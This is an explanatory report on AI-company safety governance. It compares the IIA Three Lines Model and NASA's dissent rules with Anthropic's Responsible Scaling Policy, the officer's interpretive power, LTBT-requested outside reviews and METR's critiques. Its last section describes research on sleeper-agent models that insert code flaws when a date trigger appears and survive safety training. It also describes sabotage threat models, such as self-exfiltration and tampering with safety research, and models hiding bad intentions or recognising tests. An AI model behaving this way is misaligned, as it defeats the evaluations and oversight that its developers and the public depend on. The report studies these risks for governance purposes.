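# Do an AI company's internal safety rulings bind its auditors and safety teams?

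## What it means for a ruling to bind, and the bodies involved

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety policies, which list the dangers a company will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model turns out to be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies and found that their thresholds often rest on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Somebody inside the company therefore has to decide what the policy requires in a given case. At Anthropic, much of that work falls to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. These companies also employ safety teams to find out whether a model is safe and whether the safeguards work,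 and they sometimes bring in outside auditors. When safety teams or auditors disagree with a decision, what they may conclude, investigate and report depends on the kind of authority the decision carries.

### Four things a ruling can fix

In an invented case, a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that gives "significant help" to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. Testers find that a new model guides amateurs through four of the five steps in a mock procedure and fails at the fifth. The company's oversight body (the officer, committee or board with authority to interpret the policy or approve decisions under it) rules that the model is below the threshold, because "significant help" means help with the whole route. A reviewer in the same company reads the same results and concludes that the model meets the threshold, because the fifth step is in the textbooks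 and the model has supplied everything else an amateur lacks.

The ruling might settle what the company does, what the policy means, what the reviewer concludes, or what the reviewer may examine or disclose. These four categories are a working distinction for comparing cases and do not come from company policy or the audit profession.

At a minimum, the ruling determines what the company does. The model ships with ordinary safeguards, and if part of the release is the reviewer's job, the reviewer does that part. The ruling binds the reviewer's conduct but not their opinions. This is reasonable, since otherwise any one dissenter could hold up a release indefinitely. NASA's governance directive (2023) addresses the same situation by letting a team member who thinks a decision is wrong either open a formal dissent or keep the objection and still fully support the decision.

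The ruling may also settle what the policy means, and so which criterion the reviewer applies. If "significant help" now officially means help with the whole route, the disagreement ends without anyone looking at the evidence again. The reviewer's view of the model is unchanged, but the criterion by which it failed no longer applies. There is still a decent argument for letting one office decide the reading, because two reviewers with different readings in effect enforce two policies, and engineers need to know in advance which one applies. NASA's general counsel, for instance, provides "binding formal legal opinions" on agency matters. The risk is that the people who choose the reading have already seen the test results and would like to launch. A reviewer can guard against that by reporting that the model is below the threshold on the official reading but above it on the one the text seems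 to support. It matters a good deal whether the company allows the reviewer to include the second finding.

A ruling that binds judgement goes further and obliges the reviewer to adopt "not crossed" as their own conclusion. The reviewer's signature then gives the board no second opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that when a model has crossed the threshold, the oversight body misses it one time in ten and the reviewer misses it one time in five. If their errors are independent, both miss it one time in fifty. If the reviewer must follow the ruling, the crossing is missed one time in ten and the review adds nothing. In practice, both would miss it more often than one time in fifty, because they read the same test results and will tend to make the same mistakes. A reviewer who is free to disagree will also raise some false alarms, but will catch some crossings that the oversight body misses,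 even if their judgement is only partly independent.

An oversight body can also limit what a reviewer may examine and whom they may tell. It can leave the reviewer's judgement entirely free and still declare the question closed, withhold the test transcripts, or forbid a report to the board. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, which predates the company's version 3, Anthropic publicly committed to outside reviews about once a year but confined them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could check that the right report had reached the right officer, but had no remit to find that the officer had got the answer wrong. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

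### The Three Lines Model

The reviewer in the invented case could work in the safety function, whose staff evaluate models, build safeguards and advise on risk, or in the audit function, which checks whether governance and controls work but does not run them. Which function the reviewer belongs to affects how much deference they owe to the ruling. The usual way to describe the difference between the two functions comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body.

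The IIA (2020) published the Three Lines Model to revise the older "three lines of defense" scheme, which financial regulators began to recommend after the crisis of 2007–2008. The model separates the people who own a risk, the people who support and challenge them, and the people who give assurance. Assurance is an evidence-backed statement to a board or to outsiders that the controls on a risk are adequate. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) worked out who might fill each role at an AI company.

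| Role | Task | Reports to | At an AI company, following Schuett |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Delivers the product; owns and manages its risks | Senior management, and through it the board | Product and research leads, up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer |
| Second line | Gives expertise and support; monitors and challenges the first line | Senior management, sometimes with a direct line to the board | Risk management team; legal and compliance staff who only advise |
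| Third line (internal audit) | Gives independent assurance and advice on governance and risk management | The board | Internal audit team under a chief audit executive |
| Governing body | Sets the appetite for risk; oversees management and internal audit | Shareholders and other stakeholders | Board of directors, with its risk and audit committees |

Outside auditors stand beside all of these and add further assurance when a regulator, the board or management wants it.

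The lines describe roles, and a single team or person may hold both first-line and second-line ones. The IIA is much stricter about the boundary between management and internal audit. Second-line staff challenge the first line, but their work feeds into management's decisions, so they are "never fully independent from management", whatever the organisation chart looks like. The IIA's December 2020 explainer, *The Three Lines Model*, states that people who set limits and write policy cannot also give an independent opinion of that work, because they are responsible for it. An internal auditor who takes on a management task has to find someone else to audit it.

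When an oversight body is made up of executives, its rulings are therefore management decisions, however much the executives care about safety, and are subject to internal audit. An auditor who had to accept them as correct would lose the freedom from interference that the IIA treats as the basis of the role. A board committee is different because internal audit answers to the board. Even then, the IIA gives auditors the job of telling the board things it may not expect.

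The safety function is harder to place. Schuett places company lawyers in the second line if they cannot make decisions and only give support, for example by writing legal opinions, and in the first line if they are responsible for compliance. By the same test, evaluators who run the tests and advise on the results are second line, while a safety team that decides whether the safeguards are good enough is first line. Schuett adds that technical safety teams seldom think of themselves as responsible for risk management. He also warns that "internal audit" in this model means a standing unit with its own chief, not just any check that colleagues carry out in-house. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) extends the unit's remit to model-level, system-level and governance-level controls. The governance-level controls would presumably include the way an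 oversight body reaches its rulings.

Nobody really knows how well the model works. It is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisations followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone, such as a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That survey was small and measured only perceptions. Critics whom Schuett cites complain that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show. All three complaints could clearly apply to a company where a few hundred specialists understand the product.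 The model is useful here for describing who does what, but adopting it does not show that a company's reviewers are any good.

### Advice, approval, veto and escalation

People can have several kinds of power over a release. The weakest is the power to give advice, which the decision-maker hears and may disregard. In NASA's top-level councils, the members advise, but the chair has sole authority to decide and may choose not to consult them at all. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had a similar position in the policy that Stelling and colleagues read, which also allowed the company's leadership to make decisions without the group's participation.

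If a reviewer does nothing, a release that needs their approval stops, while a release they can only veto goes ahead. A reviewer with only a veto who is too overworked to respond, or who received the file the evening before the launch, has therefore in practice consented. NASA requires approval for its most important decisions. Nobody there may accept a risk to safety or mission success without the formal concurrence of the relevant Technical Authorities, who are officials for engineering, safety and health who oversee programmes from outside them. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their representatives, must also formally agree to it. OpenAI's board has something closer to a late veto, since it may reverse a decision that the company's leaders have already made.

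Escalation takes an unresolved disagreement to a higher authority, which in a company is usually the board. It doesn't resolve the disagreement by itself, and its value depends on the procedure and on who the final authority is. At NASA, the dissenter first asks for the dissent to go on record. Both sides then write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions and reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency. Any manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

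A ruling can bind conduct and still be open to escalation. The guidance sheet *Waiver FAQs* records an older NASA rule, since replaced, under which a Technical Authority's direction on its own requirements was "binding on the Programmatic Authority", meaning the people who ran the programme. They had to either accept the direction or ask for a review higher up.

A safety reviewer whose signature a release needs becomes one of the people who decided on the release, and is then badly placed to give an independent opinion of it. The IIA avoids this by keeping auditors out of management decisions altogether, but management can ignore an auditor who has no veto. NASA instead gives its Technical Authorities real power over the decision and tries to protect their independence by other means. A safety lead with a veto, however, will face pressure at every launch and will afterwards have a reason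 to defend having said yes.

### Kinds of independence

A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. The four kinds concern the reporting line (who receives the findings), appointment (who hires and dismisses the reviewer), budget (who pays for the work) and information (who controls access to the evidence). The IIA wants the head of internal audit to have all four. The board should hire and fire that person, approve the audit plan and the resources for it, and meet them without management present. The head of audit should report primarily to the board, and may also report to a senior manager, but only for administrative purposes. Auditors should have unrestricted access to the people, resources and data they need.

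In the invented case, the reviewer might report straight to the board while the head of research allocates computing time. If the reviewer wants to run the disputed fifth step again with a better-equipped group of amateurs, but no computing time is available until after the launch, the board will get a report on only four of the five steps. This can happen even though the reviewer reports directly to the board and no one has told the reviewer what to conclude.

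A reviewer may be independent of some parts of an organisation but not others. NASA appoints and funds its Technical Authorities separately from programmes, which protects them from schedule pressure from programme managers. Their authority still comes from the Administrator, so they are not independent of the agency's leadership. NASA's inspector general provides that independence, and reports independently to the Administrator, Congress and the public.

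### What company documents leave open

Published safety policies rarely state outright whether a ruling binds anyone's judgement, but they do better on procedure. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies 50% or more for their protocols on whether to go ahead with a model, which cover matters such as who decides and on what basis. Even so, they concluded that "it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights" over significant actions such as a pause in development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, but the scores are for published commitments, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may be better or worse. Meta is among the seven because its policy does not commit to using internal audit for AI risk, although Schuett had found that the big technology companies all seem to have internal audit units.

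So a reader has to infer the answer from who decides, who may dissent, and who hears the dissent. If the officer who made a ruling also receives the objections to it, a right to object is worth little, whatever the policy promises about open discussion. It also matters which objections are permitted. A channel for reporting breaches of policy may be no use to the reviewer in the invented case, since an authorised body has ruled and nobody has broken a rule. Sometimes even the decision-maker's type of role is unclear. Stelling and colleagues scored a policy that made Anthropic's RSO responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions, and they could not determine whether the post belonged to the first line or the second.

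## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the checks on that officer's rulings

Anthropic first published its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November. By then the company was considering a further update to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* (2026). The policy gives roles to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small body separate from management that has powers over board appointments.

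### What the officer decides

The RSO is the staff member Anthropic designates to implement the policy. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of possible breaches and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

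One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the rules, approves decisions under them and hears complaints about violations. Engineers therefore get a single answer from somebody who knows the text well. But under the IIA's standard for auditors, an officer who approves a release could not also audit it. The policy doesn't give the officer a fixed term or protection against dismissal, and it doesn't bar the officer from holding another job in the company, such as running research.

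The RSO can settle a disputed phrase by interpreting it, or can try to have it changed. For a change, the CEO and RSO must propose new text, the board must approve it after consulting the LTBT, and Anthropic must publish it with a record of the differences. An interpretation requires none of these steps. Anthropic must explain publicly whether it thinks it has crossed one of its danger thresholds, but it doesn't have to publish, or even write down, the RSO's reading of a procedural rule.

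### From draft to decision

The main document the RSO approves is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It sets out the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards against them, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers every model publicly available on a chosen date and some that only staff use, so many of them are already in use when the report appears. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

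Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other staff for criticism, especially of weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually asks outsiders it trusts as well. The drafters may use the comments to improve the report. The draft and the comments then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send it, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

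Because of the last step, a specialist who thinks the report understates a risk can get that criticism to the directors, as an attachment, without having to accuse anyone of breaking the policy or persuade the RSO. But the directors receive it after the decision, and the policy doesn't specify whether they see the critic's own words or a summary. The CEO and RSO also have no duty to answer the criticism in writing, whereas a NASA manager who rejects a formal dissent must do so.

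Approval by the CEO and RSO therefore binds conduct. The procedure does not require the specialists who wrote the draft to change their minds, but it also does not give them the right to add a dissent to the published version.

### When the board and the LTBT must approve

The CEO and RSO cannot approve a report alone if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve it. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model would seriously help criminals, but that three competitors already sell models that would help them just as much. Releasing a fourth may change very little. This argument is awkward to leave to management because every company in the industry can make it at once.

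The policy does not name anyone to decide when the argument's role is "major", so the question seems to fall under the RSO's duty to interpret the policy. A report can discuss marginal risk without needing the extra votes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August 2026 report, approved of Anthropic covering both absolute and marginal risk. If the RSO rules that the marginal argument only supported a decision that was justified on other grounds, the board and the LTBT get notice of the decision instead of a vote on it. They could still see from the report how much the decision relied on the argument. A board can also overrule its chief executive regardless of the safety policy. But the directors would then have to reverse a decision already made, and the rule is meant to give them a vote beforehand.

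### A ruling that can switch off outside review

Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports. It is obliged to hold a review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" in its public version. This obligation depends on Anthropic's own judgment, because a model is highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses" the company's threshold for automated AI research and development.

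Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Or the company could observe or expect AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. In that second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce still greater acceleration.

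Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the policy's example, that factor would mean a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and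 Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not, but it was a close call, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

Suppose a company in this position cuts its public report so heavily that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. If it concludes that the threshold has been crossed, it must send every section of the report to at least one outside reviewer, with no cuts except those needed to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer must get the report within a week of the board and the LTBT, and the company must ask for public comments within 30 days. If it concludes that the threshold has not been crossed, none of this is compulsory, so the company need not give an outside reviewer the chance to tell it that its conclusion is mistaken.

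Anthropic has in practice gone beyond the rule. METR reviewed the automated-research sections of the February 2026 report and the August one, although Anthropic had not designated any of its models as over the threshold. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) wrote in an accompanying note that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published an updated review to cover the changes.

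These reviews are good evidence that the company will let outsiders disagree with it in public. But they covered one section of each report, and a company can decline to repeat a voluntary review or change its terms. For the August review, METR gave Anthropic the right to remove non-public information from the text, but kept the right to say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. In METR's broader study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

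On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the document published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

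The announcement's effect on the duty to hold an outside review is much less clear. Counting from August, the next Risk Report is due between November 2026 and February 2027. If it covers only models like Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could argue that the report includes no highly capable model and therefore does not require a review. The opposite reading is at least as plausible. The second way of meeting the threshold depends on the pace of progress across several models, which no single model can double. Unless the models behind that pace then count as highly capable, it is hard to see how meeting the threshold this way could ever trigger a review.

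The choice between the two readings still depends on the definition, although another part of the policy seems to favour the second. In a table of what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold, the entry for automated research includes Risk Reports "subject to external review". But according to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no separate plans. Choosing between the readings is a judgement call on interpretation, so it belongs to the RSO.

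Both a review and a possible delay in development depend on that choice. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it has committed to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic did slow down in some respects that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before new frontier models may help improve their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the training delay as a proactive step.

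Anthropic wrote the other condition, on redaction, differently. A report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT judges that a reader of the public version alone could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Any one of the four is enough, so a report can count as significantly redacted even if the RSO disagrees. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think too much was redacted from the public version. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

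If the LTBT finds that a report is significantly redacted, a review is compulsory only if the company has also concluded that a model crossed the threshold. If Anthropic decided whether a model is highly capable the same way it decides whether a report is significantly redacted, the LTBT could have answered "yes" by itself in August.

### What the LTBT can ask for

Version 3.2 of the policy, in force from 29 April 2026, gave the LTBT a way around this problem. Anthropic must hold an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if the LTBT asks for one. The LTBT does not have to show that a model is highly capable, that the cuts are excessive or that anyone has made a mistake. In August, it could have had every section reviewed without disputing the company's ruling that the threshold had not been crossed.

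Under the same version, the LTBT must approve the choice of reviewers, so management can't pick a friendly one on its own. The reviewers must know the field, including how tests of AI models can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal ties to anyone there. The organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on pleasing companies like Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News, although AI companies give it access to their models and the computing credits to use them.

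When Mowshowitz wrote about the August report, the LTBT had not used its power to request a review of the report. He thought it should request one next time at the latest. The trustees may have thought a request unnecessary because METR was about to begin about eleven weeks of work on the company's internal data. No public record shows whether they discussed making a request.

A request for an outside review can achieve only so much. The review may be public or private, and the policy does not specify who chooses. Because the review covers a Risk Report, the reviewer may not see the RSO's interpretation of a procedural rule if it never appears in a report. The reviewer's opinion also does not undo a decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, but for now reviews can arrive weeks after the CEO and RSO have approved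 it.

The LTBT also has to know when to ask, and the reports, internal feedback and regular briefings it receives all come from the company. Its reporting line is quite independent, but its information is less so.

The trust's members can also leave to work for Anthropic. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, stepped down to become the company's first global affairs chief, reporting to its president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* (2026). The trust has four members, and a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its management, though Cuéllar's move is no evidence that he was lenient as a trustee. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover outside reviewers and not trustees, so any rule on such moves would have to be in another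 document.

### Reporting a breach

Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, under their own names or anonymously. They must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, correct any violation it substantiates, keep a record and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

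Complaints about the RSO pose an obvious difficulty. Under the reporting policy Anthropic published in December 2025, they went to the company's president. This kept them away from the RSO but within management, one step from the CEO, who makes the main decisions with the RSO. Version 3.4 improves on this by requiring at least one recipient to be a board member, but an executive with a board seat would qualify. The policy also does not expressly exclude the RSO from the investigation.

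AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, examined the December version and stressed its narrow scope. It covered suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while Anthropic handled other misconduct, including violations of law, under unpublished policies. Research partners and organisations that test models for Anthropic seemed able to use it too. Anthropic released an update to staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

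The informal route could be useful where the policy is ambiguous, which is also where a formal report is weakest. For example, an engineer who thinks that marginal risk played a major role in a decision, and that the board and the LTBT should have voted, can report the missing vote. If the RSO has already ruled that the role was minor, the investigator has to decide whether that ruling resolves the report or should itself be investigated, and the policy does not settle this. It is also unclear whether a complaint that the RSO misread a rule counts as a complaint about the RSO's "conduct", which would bring in a board member.

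Employees have some protection if they raise a concern outside the company. Anthropic has committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and any non-disparagement clause it does include in an agreement must leave them free to raise those concerns.

### Must a compliance reviewer accept the officer's reading?

Anthropic also promises two reviews of whether it follows its own policy. One is internal and takes place "regularly". The policy doesn't specify how often, who carries it out, or who reads the result, so the RSO's own staff could do it and report to the RSO without breaching the wording.

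The other is the yearly outside review. Version 3.4 still limits this review to procedure, as did the earlier version that Stelling and colleagues scored. The review therefore does not cover whether the CEO and RSO were right about the threshold in August.

Procedural questions can depend on substantive judgments. Whether the board and the LTBT should have voted on a report is a procedural question, but the answer depends on how much the report relied on the marginal-risk argument. A reviewer who accepts the RSO's view that it relied on the argument very little will find that all required approvals were given, while one who reads the report independently may conclude that the board's and the LTBT's approvals are missing.

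The policy does not specify which of these the reviewer should do. It gives the RSO authority to interpret it, which suggests that a reviewer starts from the official reading, but it does not describe the RSO's interpretations as final or as binding on anyone who checks the company's work. The rules for outside reviewers of Risk Reports are far more explicit. Anthropic asks these reviewers whether they disagree with its key claims and why, and it does not restrict what they may publish, except for confidential information.

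Outsiders have used that kind of freedom to interpret the policy themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote in November that, on her reading of her colleagues' research and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The compliance reviewer has no comparable protection, and its freedom to disagree presumably depends on its contract with Anthropic.

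A published review might show how this works in practice. Anthropic has not promised to publish the results, and its public page on the policy, last updated on 26 May 2026, contains none. The page does include Anthropic's own account, from October 2024, of how well it had followed the first version of the policy, which lists four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of how well models work autonomously. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one field, it had not designed the tests to show the safety margin the policy required.

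Two of the four shortfalls depended partly on how the policy was interpreted. Anthropic described the definition of the testing interval as ambiguous and wrote that another ambiguity "could be interpreted" as requiring a change to the policy before anyone replaced the tasks. To its credit, it counted both cases as shortfalls. It also judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it resolved the ambiguities by rewriting the policy, extending the interval from three months to six. If the RSO had ruled beforehand that the old text allowed the new tasks, a reviewer who had to accept that ruling would have found three shortfalls instead of four.

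## Anthropic's internal stress-testing reviews of its own risk reports

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for mistakes in the company's arguments that its models are safe. ("Alignment" here means getting a model to act as its developers intend.) One group writes a report arguing that the risk from a model is low, and the stress-testing team writes a separate assessment of it. The CEO and the RSO make the final decision. The team is therefore in much the same position as the reviewer in the invented case.

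### The team and its two jobs

In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk that predates the company's 2025 pilot of these reviews, the stress-testing team's leader called the team a "second line of defense". The first line is the staff who test models and build safeguards, and the stress-testing team looks for flaws in their work. Anthropic's policy at the time committed it to ask internal teams for feedback on every report about a model's capabilities or safeguards.

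"Second line" is about right in the IIA's terms too, which means that the team could not also serve as internal audit.

The team also studies what it calls model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately cause to misbehave to study the problem, much as biologists study a disease in mice. In one project, the team built models that inserted security flaws into code when the date appeared to be in the following year. Further training meant to make the models honest and harmless did not remove this behavior.

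The leader saw this work as a source of test cases, because an argument for a model's safety is suspect if it would also apply to a model that researchers know is unsafe. The leader also thought the work could show how serious the risks are, in case somebody needs to argue for a pause. The company employs the reviewers, but they also have a professional interest in finding problems.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

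In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed how likely Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began drafting, was to commit sabotage. They defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company's control would count. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

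Four people wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the stress-testing team, and METR wrote an external review. Anthropic published all three documents on 28 October 2025.

The authors first made the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. They then explained why each of nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe contributed little risk. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, lead author Bowman (2025) recalled that the work took about six months. Much of it consisted of finding out from people across the company who would notice if the model did something strange, and how fast they would respond.

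Little depended on the answer, and the model had already been on sale since May. Anthropic (2025) explained in the full report that the document was "not currently load-bearing" under the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company had already determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold for automating AI research. The stress-testing team had written a separate report on the evidence Anthropic used to rule that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. That report dealt more directly with a ruling, but Anthropic gave it to METR and left it out of the public document.

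For the pilot, both sets of reviewers could read every passage Anthropic cut from the public version, and the company asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. According to Bowman, the internal team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and ran its own analysis of many of the results. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues reported that both sets of reviewers endorsed the assessment of the risk but doubted the evidence or reasoning in places.

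That agreement is fairly loose, since two people could both endorse "very low" while holding quite different estimates. The authors did not put a number on the phrase because they did not think they understood the nine routes well enough to agree on a probability.

### What METR found weak

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would probably overturn the main conclusion. It found no critical ones. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic dealt with many of the original objections and METR added some new ones.

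Two of the three significant objections were about how much the evidence could show. Anthropic had argued that a model with bad intentions would almost certainly have revealed them somewhere in the reasoning it writes before answering. METR thought a model might have such intentions without ever writing them down. It also thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that Opus 4 behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. The remaining objection was that Anthropic had rated how complicated various acts of sabotage would be without explaining how it reached the ratings. The difficulty of interfering with safety research, for instance, depends on what precautions the company takes.

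One of METR's minor objections concerned the stress-testing team's own speciality. Anthropic had trained a model with a hidden fault and reported that human and AI auditors could find it. METR objected that the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it did little to show that the auditors would catch something rare or subtle. An outside opinion is particularly useful here because the internal reviewers might be inclined to trust a method they use themselves.

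METR still agreed with the conclusion. Opus 4 was not very capable, and experience with earlier models made the worrying possibilities unlikely.

### A wrong answer about training

Early in its review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the absence of bad intentions in its reasoning is weaker evidence that it has none. Several of the report's arguments depended on that evidence.

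Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. In the published version, it acknowledges that training "likely disincentivized" the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and that Anthropic had moved away from the practice in newer models.

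This looks like an honest mistake, since Anthropic investigated and corrected it. But a request from outside led to the correction, even though the internal team was reviewing the same report with full access at the time. Employees may be less likely to ask for proof of what everyone at their company believes.

METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

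### Publishing without agreement

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews but did not accept every concern in them. They thought more discussion and time could have settled some of the disagreements. Because the subject was timely, they published the report as it was instead of waiting for a consensus, and noted some possible improvements in an appendix.

This was a good decision for readers, who could compare the report with two sets of criticisms. If Anthropic had insisted on consensus first, the reviewers would have faced pressure to drop their objections, or the authors might have weakened their claims to satisfy them. The procedure was still much more limited than NASA's formal dissent process. Both sides put their positions in writing, but the published account describes no appeal to a more senior person who had to choose between them and give reasons.

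Everyone also agreed on the main conclusion, so the pilot could not show what Anthropic would do if its own team rejected one.

### Internal reviews in 2026

According to Bowman, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to write a similar report for every future model that advances the frontier. As part of complying with its policy, Anthropic had prepared a sabotage report by the time it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It again gave the stress-testing team the redacted passages.

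The team wrote a review of that report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists a draft of that review among the non-public evidence Anthropic supplied. It is unclear whether Anthropic published the final version.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more reservations than before. It disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations Anthropic uses to look for harmful goals in a model. METR (2026) said in a summary that evaluation awareness (a model detecting that it is being tested) might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment, whereas it had mostly agreed with the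 most similar claim in the pilot.

Its other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR did not expect to reliably detect worrying new abilities.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers led METR to drop or downgrade an objection. Readers of the public report cannot check those answers. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could complete a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

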